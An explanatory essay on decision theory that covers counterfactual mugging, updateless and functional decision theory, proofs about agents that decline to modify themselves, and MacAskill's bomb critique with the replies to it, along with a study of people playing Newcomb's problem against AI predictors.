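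Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI story shifted people towards evidential reasoning. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy very well. With prizes of $1 and $3, evidential reasoning favours one-boxing only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the AI groups put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some one-boxers said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. If they succeeded, they would get nothing, because the AI would have left Box B empty. And 15% to 26% of people gave up a free dollar even when a random device had filled the box, which suggests that some of them were confused or careless.

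One-boxing reduced these people's average earnings by 10.7% if the AI always "predicted" one-boxing, and by 42.9% if it always "predicted" two-boxing. They acted as if they had bound themselves before a reliable predictor examined them, but they had made no such commitment and there was no predictor.

The effect also appeared in scenarios without boxes and with human predictors. In the third study, 303 people read stories such as one about a company that makes job offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere. They chose the equivalent of one box in 26.7% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert did, and 10.6% when nobody did.

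In the last study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. One-boxing in this group declined, but 30.6% still did it in the final round, twice the rate with the random generator. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that people keep believing the AI can predict their choices even after it repeatedly fails. However, repeated play also gives people an ordinary causal reason to take one box early on, since they might hope to teach the AI to expect it. That reason is gone by the fifth round, so it can't easily explain why some people still took only one box then.

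## Counterfactual mugging: keeping a commitment that was never made

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays gets nothing back, unlike a one-boxer, who gives up $1,000 but usually goes home with a million. Vladimir Nesov introduced the case on LessWrong in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) retell it with smaller sums in *Understanding Trust*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules and trusts the predictor. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $10.

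Judged in advance, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse. Paying would cause a loss of $10 and no gain. It would also be evidence that the agent would have received $100 on tails, but this isn't good news to an agent that knows the coin landed heads. Gauthier's later rule gives the same answer, because an agent that pays ends up worse off than if it had never been disposed to.

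The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability p, a payer expects 50p − 5 dollars and a refuser expects 50 − 50p, so paying is the better policy whenever p is above 0.55.

The two farmers who shared their harvest had made an agreement, but Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it never had a chance to bind itself. If it had, the value of doing so would have depended on when it did it. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast on a scan of the agent taken the day before the toss. Before the scan, a causal decision theorist would pay up to $45 for a device that forced it to pay on heads. Between the scan and the toss, it regards the forecast as fixed, so the device would only expose it to an average loss of $5, and it would pay up to that much to avoid having the device. An evidential decision theorist would still pay up to $45 for the device then,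 because having it would be evidence of a favourable scan. After seeing heads, either would pay up to $10 to be rid of it.

As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that might be the predictor's simulation has an ordinary causal reason to pay. The predictor needs to simulate the agent only when the coin lands tails, and it shows the simulated agent a coin that has landed heads. An agent that sees heads might therefore think it equally likely to be real or simulated. If it cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, the same as the policy was worth before the coin toss.

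### Arguments about paying

In the discussion under Nesov's post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you had better pay when somebody asks. Another, who worked on AI, said that any agent that refuses in situations like this will rewrite itself to pay in them, and that decision theories which recommend their own replacement weren't worth much of his time. This is a good argument about coins that nobody has tossed yet. It doesn't apply to the coin that has just landed, since a refuser sees no benefit in changing its mind about that one. (Son of CDT makes the same exception for old forecasts.)

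Sceptics replied that an agent can only precommit beforehand, and one asked, "why stick with an agreement you never made?" Another reader tried to make paying seem natural with a story about a lottery. A company is selling the last two $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would give Bob his $100 back, and the ticket was a good bet. But you have reason to keep Bob's goodwill, and he would presumably have given you the prize even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. The predictor is not your friend and would not reward someone who refuses to pay, so the story gives only weak support to paying it.

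A variant called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to dismiss. In a version with small sums, the predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $90 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The objection that the policy's benefits all lie in a world that never happened therefore doesn't apply. But because the $100 depends only on what the agent would have done on the other result, handing over the $10 on this one still earns it nothing. Parfit could again say that being disposed to pay is useful but that paying is irrational.

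Another reader imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who rewards anyone who would have refused the first one. Suppose No-mega gives refusers $100, and the agent meets No-mega with probability q and the first predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is worth 45(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 100q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.31. One reply was that an agent standing in front of the first predictor knows that it exists, whereas No-mega remains wildly improbable. Someone who defends paying on updateless grounds can't use that reply, because it relies on what the agent learned by meeting the first predictor. They have to say instead that No-mega was less likely than the first predictor even before the agent met either.

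### Dai's world programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. It described what people now call UDT but did not use that name. Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" that he had not yet published, and Dai assembled an alternative from ideas already circulating on the forum.

Dai imagines the world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. Choosing an output means choosing what happens everywhere the program calls that subroutine or another that must return the same output. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program of a few lines, using Nesov's original sums. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs the algorithm with "heads" as its input and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". If the coin lands tails, the program runs the predictor to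 find what the algorithm outputs when its input is "heads", and adds $10,000 if the predictor returns "pay".

If the algorithm returns "pay", the agent ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays if it believes that its answer makes the predictor's answer sufficiently more likely to match. With these sums, paying must raise the chance of the reward after tails by more than one percentage point.

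The agent never sets the probability of tails to zero. It uses the observation "heads" only to identify which input it is responding to. Dai gives an example in which this approach still leads to ordinary Bayesian behaviour. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability of red before each draw. It wants the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, the proportion of red balls left. Its answer after a red ball doesn't affect its score in the cases where the first ball was white, so it can ignore those cases.

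Dai left two large gaps. The agent needs a way to estimate what follows from its algorithm returning one answer rather than another. Dai called this a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but did not supply one. Dai also left others to translate the agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory more formally but treats the mathematical intuition as a given function, so the first gap remains.

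### Two versions of the theory

The version in Dai's first post is now called UDT 1.0. Write π*(o) for what the agent does after observation o, p for its prior and u for its utility. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses

π*(o) = argmax over acts a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

where "argmax" means the act for which the expectation is highest. The agent supposes that it responds to o by doing a, and asks how well things would then go on average, including in cases where it never observes o. In the mugging, supposing that it pays on heads gives $45 and supposing that it refuses gives 0. Evidential decision theory has almost the same formula, except that it also takes o as known.

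Dai had assumed that an agent choosing the best response to each observation would end up with the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found a counterexample. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each.

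Suppose the agent's prior gives only a 20% chance that it presses green on the other turn. Pressing green now is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. It would press green only if it thought that chance was above one in three. It may reason the same way on the other turn, and then it ends up with $5 when it could have had $10. If nobody told the agent which turn it was on, it would observe the same thing on both turns, so a single choice would settle both and it would press green.

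Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = argmax over policies π of E_p(u | π* = π)

The button game has four policies, and pressing green on both turns has the highest value. The agent adopts that policy and looks up what to press. McAllister points out that the agent needs to do the calculation only once, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the agent later observes.

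*UDT1.01*, a forum post from 2024, explains the difference by treating the agent in each possible situation as a separate player. Under ordinary updating, these players have conflicting aims because each cares only about its own situation. Under UDT 1.0, they all want the same thing but choose separately, so they can still get stuck at an outcome that none of them can improve alone, such as both pressing red. Under UDT 1.1, the players agree on everything in advance.

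Working out this agreement takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose the agent chooses between two acts at each of ten steps and makes one of two observations between steps. It could have any of 1,023 histories when it acts, so there are 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* argues that no shortcut can work in general, because for any policy one can invent a world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others. A practical version would have to assume something about the kinds of worlds the agent might meet. It would also need a sensible prior, which is another source of objections to the theory.

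### Proofs that an updateless agent leaves itself alone

An agent that already does what it would have wanted to commit to doing should have no use for commitments. People had believed this about UDT since 2009, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof when they wrote *Understanding Trust*. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them doesn't want to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. Earlier research on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this research because it limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that agents who reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle.

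An agent may be able to modify itself so that it is forced to respond in a certain way to certain later observations. Demski and colleagues pair each such self-modification with a double, an act that looks the same to any onlooker but leaves the agent unchanged. If a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, for example, the double is the robot convincingly pretending to do so. Any policy π that includes self-modifications can then be turned into an "effective policy", eff(π), by replacing each self-modification with its double and writing the behaviour it would have forced directly into the policy. The effective policy looks the same from outside but involves no self-modification.

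The first theorem assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on effective behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π* = π₁) = E_p(u | π* = π₂)

Because eff(π) contains no self-modifications, converting it again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective behaviour and, by fairness, the same expected utility. Since every policy with self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

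A robot that learns at breakfast that it will face the mugging at noon could rewire itself to pay, or it could pretend to rewire itself and then pay anyway. Either policy is worth $45. A robot that uses causal or evidential decision theory can't rely on the second, because it will refuse at noon if the coin lands heads. It would therefore spend up to $45 on rewiring to bind its later self, provided that no scan has taken place yet. A UDT 1.1 robot will pay at noon without rewiring, so it has no need to bind its later self and would spend nothing on doing so.

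The fairness assumption is necessary because a predictor who gave $100 to any robot that had been rewired would make rewiring worthwhile. The assumption excludes worlds where an agent is penalised for the language its code is written in or for how it reaches its decisions. The theorem allows the agent to make a modification it is indifferent to, but only if its prior ranks the resulting behaviour as equally good.

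An agent's lack of desire to change its decision theory is only modest evidence for that theory. The causal decision theorist in Retro Blackmail doesn't want to change either, and it loses $100 million. A UDT agent differs in that its satisfaction comes from a calculation that includes the cases a causal decision theorist regards as settled.

Demski and colleagues find their first theorem "not very satisfying" for a different reason. UDT 1.1 chooses everything in a single calculation, so there is no earlier self deciding whether to trust a later one. No powerful agent could work this way, because it would have to think afresh when it met a new situation. Demski and colleagues want a proof that meets what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which requires that an agent can trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

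### What UDT 1.0 has to assume

UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because it considers one response at a time and can be unsure about the others. But it sometimes prefers to modify itself. In the button game, suppose the agent could press green on its first turn and also rewire itself to press green on its second. This would be worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red and $2 for pressing green without rewiring, so the agent would strictly prefer to rewire itself.

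The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each act in that policy to be at least as good as the act it will actually take. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green on both turns is the better policy, but the agent judges each green press to be worse than a red one. Given this assumption and fairness, no self-modification can be strictly best. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so each act in it is at least as good as the actual act, and none of those acts is a self-modification.

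Demski and colleagues complain that this makes the agent trust itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it thinks its own decisions are good. Their third theorem tries to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. It covers only modifications that change a single other response and can't trigger further modifications. The proof compares the following quantities, where a "plain" act is one that involves no self-modification:

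value of rewiring

= value of pretending to rewire, given that the agent later does what the rewiring would have forced

≤ value of the best pair of acts, the first of them plain

≤ value of the best plain act now, given that the later self does its part of the best pair

= value of the best plain act now, given that the later self follows UDT 1.0

= value of the best plain act now

The first step is a more detailed version of fairness, and the second holds because no pair can beat the best one. The third requires the agent to have faith in maximising, which means expecting a later self that picks its part of the best pair to do at least as well as if the agent had found that act itself. The fourth assumes the later self would choose the same act whether it looked for the best response on its own or for its part of the best pair, which again excludes games like the button game. The last step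 requires the agent to be certain it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which act that will produce.

In this proof, one self does reason about another whose choice it can't foresee, but Demski and colleagues remain dissatisfied. They compare the faith in maximising to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that this nearly violates the Vingean Principle. The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. They hope to allow more kinds of self-modification, but expect some limits to remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn whether the change was good.

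They describe these results as sketches. Still, the contrast between the two versions of UDT suggests that dropping the update is enough to make an agent pay the mugger, but that the agent may still want to bind itself if it can't coordinate with its other selves.

### When an updateless agent uses its evidence

Demski and colleagues also ask how much evidence an updateless agent should disregard. Suppose the coin is biased, every possible bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If the chance of heads is h, the $10 loss has weight h and the $100 gain has weight 1 − h, so paying is worthwhile as long as

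10h < 100(1 − h)

which means h must be below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, the agent's estimate of h is 11/12. Should it refuse?

Whether the agent should pay depends on what the predictor does on tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after ten practice heads, paying now can earn the reward only in cases that began with ten heads, so the agent should use its estimate and refuse. But the predictor might instead consider every series of practice tosses the agent could have seen, and set the chance of the reward equal to the overall chance that the agent would have paid. Paying after ten heads then also helps the agent in cases where the practice tosses came out differently. Tails was far more likely in many of those cases, so the agent should pay no matter which practice tosses it has seen.

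More generally, an agent using UDT acts as if it had updated whenever its response to an observation has a negligible effect on how likely each observation is and on how well it does after the others. This is true of the urn and presumably of most everyday decisions. For example, an updateless agent that sees rain takes an umbrella, because that choice doesn't affect the chance of rain or how well the agent does on sunny days.

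*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes that updateless choice is cooperation with one's past self. On this view, the umbrella case involves no conflict, because the past self would want the agent to use the new information. Counterfactual mugging does involve a conflict, even though the past self never heard of the game and asked for nothing. The agent has to cooperate with what its past self would have wanted.

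### Updating and causation as separate choices

Choosing a decision theory involves two separate choices, though UDT is sometimes listed as a third option alongside causal and evidential decision theory, which suggests that an agent has to pick one of the three. The mechanised causal graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use make the two choices easier to see. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. In the mugging, the coin affects the decision because the agent sees how it landed. The coin, the decision and the forecast all affect the payoff.

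A mechanised graph gives each variable an extra node that fixes how the variable responds to its causes. For the agent's decision D, this node is the agent's decision rule D̃, which could be "pay if the coin lands heads". One arrow runs from D̃ to D, and another runs from D̃ to the forecast because a good predictor responds to the agent's rule. The forecast can't respond to the decision itself, because the agent never has to make that decision if the coin lands tails.

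A causal decision theorist who has seen heads treats his act D as set from outside, which cuts the arrow from his rule D̃ to D, so the act tells him nothing about the forecast. An evidential decision theorist treats paying as evidence about her rule and therefore about the forecast, but on heads the payoff doesn't depend on the forecast. To act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act, both have to evaluate the rule D̃ instead of the act D and stop taking the coin's result as known. The first change alone would not make either of them pay, because once heads is taken as known, the rule "pay" only costs $10.

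Either theorist can make both changes without giving up their view of causation. The evidential decision theorist then maximises E[U | D̃], and the causal decision theorist maximises E[U | do(D̃)]. Functional decision theory uses the second formula too, but treats everything that computes the same function as changing together. MacDermott and colleagues work out what all six combinations recommend in Newcomb's problem, the glass boxes and a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The same method gives the last column of this table:

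| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Glass boxes, million visible | Dilemma against a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate | refuse |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect | refuse |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate | refuse |
| EDT without updating | one box | one box | cooperate | pay |
| CDT without updating | one box | one box | defect | pay |
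| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | pay |

In the glass boxes and the mugging, the result depends only on whether the agent updates. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the players observe nothing before they choose, so updating is irrelevant and the result depends on whether the agent treats its copy's choice as tied to its own. CDT without updating still loses in Retro Blackmail because it doesn't treat the blackmailer's prediction as tied to its own choice.

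Dai's own theory is less clearly in one row or the other. The formulas for UDT 1.0 and 1.1 are evidential, because they use the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent follows a policy. But Dai's theory seems to recommend smoking in the lesion case, where updateless EDT might not, and he writes of the "logical consequences" of returning an output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer to group it with FDT.

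The theories in the table also differ in what an agent would have to know to use them. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, which one can find by recording the rules similar agents follow and how well they do. For updateless CDT, one could in principle run an experiment that assigned decision rules to agents at random. FDT requires knowing what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, and nobody has described an experiment that would show this. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about cases like the smoking lesion, and philosophers already dispute whether those cases are well defined.

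## The bomb: the case against updateless choice

An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging loses only $10. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which the same reasoning leads an agent to its death. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note in which she explains that she predicted you would take Right. Nobody will predict your behaviour again, so you gain nothing by showing what sort of person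 you are.

### Before and after seeing the bomb

Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb there, you die only if the predictor makes a mistake. The expected cost of this policy is

10^−24 × $10,000,000 = $10^−17

which is a minute fraction of a cent. If your policy is to take Right when you see a bomb, she will almost certainly foresee it and you will pay the $100. Judged in advance, the policy of taking Left is better unless you value your life at more than $10^26. People accept much bigger risks to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. UDT and FDT therefore recommend Left.

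Once you see the bomb, taking Left costs you $10 million and taking Right costs you $100. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take Right, because taking Left would neither remove the bomb nor be evidence of a better outcome.

Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that MacAskill's post doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. The agent's response to a bomb then doesn't affect the forecast, so UDT recommends Right, as the other theories do. The theories disagree only if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

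An updateless agent takes Left only if it trusts the description of the case. Suppose its prior includes a chance q that the predictor is a fraud who always plants a bomb. The policy of taking Left then costs about q × $10 million, so the agent takes Right if q is above 1 in 100,000. Anyone who actually found such a bomb should think fraud far more likely than a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. But critics can stipulate that there is no fraud. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett allows that someone deciding what to program into an AI may dismiss a case because no AI would ever face it, but thinks a theory of ideal rationality must still handle such cases.

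### Choosing a certain loss

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows what state the world is in and what each act would lead to should choose the act with the best result. A Bayesian might object that nobody is ever certain of such things. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

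MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, is weaker than one that Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which forbids any act the agent knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. An evidential decision theorist violates Schwarz's principle in Newcomb's problem, because she takes one box even though she knows that taking both would get her $1,000 more. She doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because she can't see what is in the opaque box. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore both accept Guaranteed Payoffs.

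Supporters of FDT can't accept this principle, and they had rejected it before anyone thought of the bomb, so quoting it at them will not change their minds. They already think that an agent should leave $1,000 in a glass box and that a hitchhiker should pay once she is safely in town, though both choices are certain losses. The bomb is a harder case for them because the agent that takes Left has received nothing from its policy and is about to die to save $100. The hitchhiker, by contrast, has her life and the one-boxer has a million dollars, so each can regard the money given up as the price of something received.

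Schwarz makes a related complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he calls FDT's recommendations "insane". He thinks FDT's supporters have noticed that a disposition such as never paying blackmailers is useful, and wrongly concluded that the acts it produces are right. When a reader argued that FDT agents do better on average, Schwarz suggested instead comparing how each kind of agent does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish causal decision theorists usually win on that test, since it leaves out the problems an agent avoids by being known to use FDT. Schwarz admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

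He also argues that FDT considers more than the agent's own disposition. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 40 and a happy one 100. Let p be the chance that his father would not have had him if FDT recommended against having children. Remaining childless is then worth 100(1 − p). When p is above 0.6, this is less than 40, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

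One reader objected that the story is impossible, because the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. That seems enough to answer the objection, since an agent chooses based on its beliefs.

### The losing gambler

Abram Demski argues in a reply to MacAskill's post that an agent with the policy of taking Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than an agent that takes Right. He compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then complains that the bet was irrational. It was still a good bet, and FDT gives the branch with the bomb only the tiny probability it has in the story.

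Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it. Demski would then judge a decision theory by how well agents using it do across that whole process, including the cases where no bomb appears. On this view, MacAskill starts the evaluation too late. Demski also takes the claim that UDT "gets the most utility" to mean that it achieves the highest expected value according to its own prior.

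The comparison with the gambler is of limited help because he has already lost his money and has nothing left to decide, while the agent facing the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but can refuse to hand over his stake, with no chance of punishment or shame. Being right to make the bet doesn't settle whether he should now pay, though Demski's reply assumes it does.

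Some defenders argue that someone who sees the bomb is probably a simulation. This reply only partly succeeds under causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose the agent cares about what happens to the real agent, even if it is the simulation itself. If it expects to take Left, it should be almost certain that it is the simulation, because a real agent that takes Left almost never sees a bomb. Taking Left then saves the real agent $100. But if it expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent would both almost always see a bomb, so it is about equally likely to be either, and taking Left would be a terrible gamble. CDT therefore permits either choice, depending on which one the agent already expects to make.

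As in Newcomb's problem, the reply fails for an agent that cares only about itself. Such an agent cares what it chooses only if it is real, and in that case taking Left will kill it. Dai conceded that this argument for Right "actually works", at least for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values. UDT can't represent selfish values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but did not know what to tell someone who replied that she had made no such commitment. He thought the problem mattered less for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to build one with selfish values.

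Schwarz rejected a similar defence of refusing blackmail more bluntly, saying he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

### Which computations count as the same

MacAskill has other objections that apply to FDT but not to every form of updateless choice. One is that FDT requires a fact about whether a predictor is computing the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same abroad, but the same thing if it has the opposite meaning there. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is correct, and so no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's decision procedure.

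He also imagines a series of cases in which a lesion gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski was not troubled by this, because every theory that maximises something switches its advice when one option becomes slightly better than another. He took the calculator objection much more seriously, and agreed that FDT faces a big challenge until someone explains its counterfactuals. But he thought that anyone who believes minds are computations also needs there to be a fact about which computation a physical system is running.

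Even a complete answer would not make Left more attractive. Demski notes that an ordinary decision tree that includes the predictor's error rate gives the same verdict on the bomb as updateless reasoning, so that verdict doesn't depend on exotic counterfactuals.

### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks causal decision theory can keep what is valuable in FDT. In what he calls global CDT, we judge acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected causal effects, and accept that the verdicts may differ. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, because others can often tell what you are like and treat you accordingly. This is close to Parfit's view of the hitchhiker, but MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because he considers the act irrational and the disposition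 rational.

The proposal also changes what it means for FDT to "win". MacAskill compares decision theories to chess, where checkmate decides who has won but players follow advice such as not bringing the queen out early. If FDT is a standard for right acts, its supporters can't defend it on the grounds that agents who use it get rich. If it is advice, its value depends on the agent's surroundings, as Schwarz also points out. The best advice for a real agent would probably be a set of rough rules unlike any of these theories.

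In the bomb case, global CDT recommends becoming a person who would take Left, provided you can do so before the predictor examines you. It also implies that such a person acts wrongly if she sees a bomb and takes Left. Once the predictor has made her forecast, global CDT gives you no reason to acquire the disposition. Demski asks why MacAskill doesn't also evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. If setting that output counts as also affecting the predictor's simulation, "Left" is the best output, and global CDT recommends the same output as FDT. MacAskill could accept this and still distinguish the output from the act.

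### A theory of commitment

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, published in July 2026, concedes more to the critics. It begins with a point nearly everyone agrees on, that if you could commit yourself not to pay a blackmailer who is good at predicting you, you should. Schmied then proposes the "great commitment", which is to resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational."

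Schmied reworks MacAskill's case so that the forecast is clearly about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. He replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, and imagines the thoughts of a committed person. She is terrified and considers taking the glitter, but finds she can't betray her past self, so she takes Left and burns to death.

The proposal keeps FDT's practical advice but gives up the claim that following it is rational at the moment of choice. It also drops any suggestion that the agent can change the past or help people in other realities. Schmied thinks humans can make such a commitment, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it while facing a live bomb.

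The great commitment is what Schmied calls "tautologically good" only for predictions made after the agent commits. A causal decision theorist who commits today would, like Son of CDT, make an exception for a predictor who examined him years ago. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. That is reasonable in everyday life, but in MacAskill's story the predictor has already simulated the agent, so the proposal supports taking Left only if the agent committed before the simulation.

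Schmied also criticises global CDT, using a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for money because the digit is odd, and would have paid out if it had been even. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently, so once you know it is odd, judging dispositions by their effects gives you no reason to pay, unless you happened to acquire the disposition earlier. The great commitment covers this case because it has you work out afresh what you would have wanted to commit to.

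Schmied doesn't hold the view he proposes. He offers it to start a conversation with people who find FDT absurd, and thinks it fails in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysics. In a reply to a reader on his site, he says he agrees with FDT's supporters that the locally irrational act is the correct one, but thinks they haven't properly explained why. His series *Decision theory and metaphysics* aims to defend the metaphysical claims they would need.

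Dai objected to the proposal from the other side. He thought the meaning of "rational" was worth arguing about. He saw no reason to concede that we should make our future selves irrational before ruling out the simpler view that we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. This would make the dispute less heated, but someone looking at the bomb would still have to decide which facet to follow.

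### Committing from ignorance

The agent facing the bomb knew the odds, but an updateless agent can also do badly because its prior was bad. In MacAskill's example, you believe a priori that you like avocado sandwiches, but you taste both avocado and hummus and find that you prefer hummus. He thinks FDT would have you order avocado. Demski answers that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to order whichever you turn out to like, so UDT orders hummus. This answer is right, but only because the prior gave some probability to your liking hummus, and because what you order if you discover one preference doesn't affect what happens if you discover the other.

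In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents whose priors leave out some possibility altogether. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against a predictor, which forecasts what she will do and then moves first. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to keep going whatever happens, an ordinary predictor foresees this and swerves, so the policy looks perfect.

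But Alice has never considered that the predictor might be crazy and keep going no matter what she does. If she had given this a probability of c, always keeping going would have been worth −10c. Swerving whenever the predictor keeps going would have been worth −1, because both kinds of predictor would then keep going. So she should have planned to swerve if c was above 0.1.

Now she sees the predictor coming straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that the predictor might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this discovery and crashes. An open-minded one works out what probability she would have given a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it, and follows the policy that is best under that revised prior. If she settles on 0.5, keeping going has an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

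She still doesn't update in the ordinary way. If she revises her prior to 0.05, she values continuing at only −0.5, so she doesn't swerve even though she can see that she is about to crash. So open-mindedness doesn't help with the bomb, where the agent considered every possibility from the beginning and has nothing to revise.

Being open-minded also makes Alice exploitable. An ordinary predictor who knows that she will have second thoughts can keep going just to provoke them, and she will swerve and get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by refusing to revise its policy whenever revising would let someone take advantage of it, but that agent crashes into crazy predictors. They show that no agent can always avoid exploitation and also always follow the policy that its revised prior favours, and they prefer the agent that sometimes gets exploited.

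### Which prior to use

Open-mindedness requires Alice to know what her prior should have been. Macé and colleagues leave this to a separate theory and discuss some candidates. One treats all possibilities as equally likely, which might give her 0.5. Another, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If she had given two kinds of predictor 60% and 40%, and now gives 20% to a third, the first two would fall to 48% and 32%. Critics of this rule point out that thinking of a new possibility can itself be a reason to favour one of the old ones. Alice might also discover better principles for choosing priors, but Macé and colleagues say it isn't clear that any exist.

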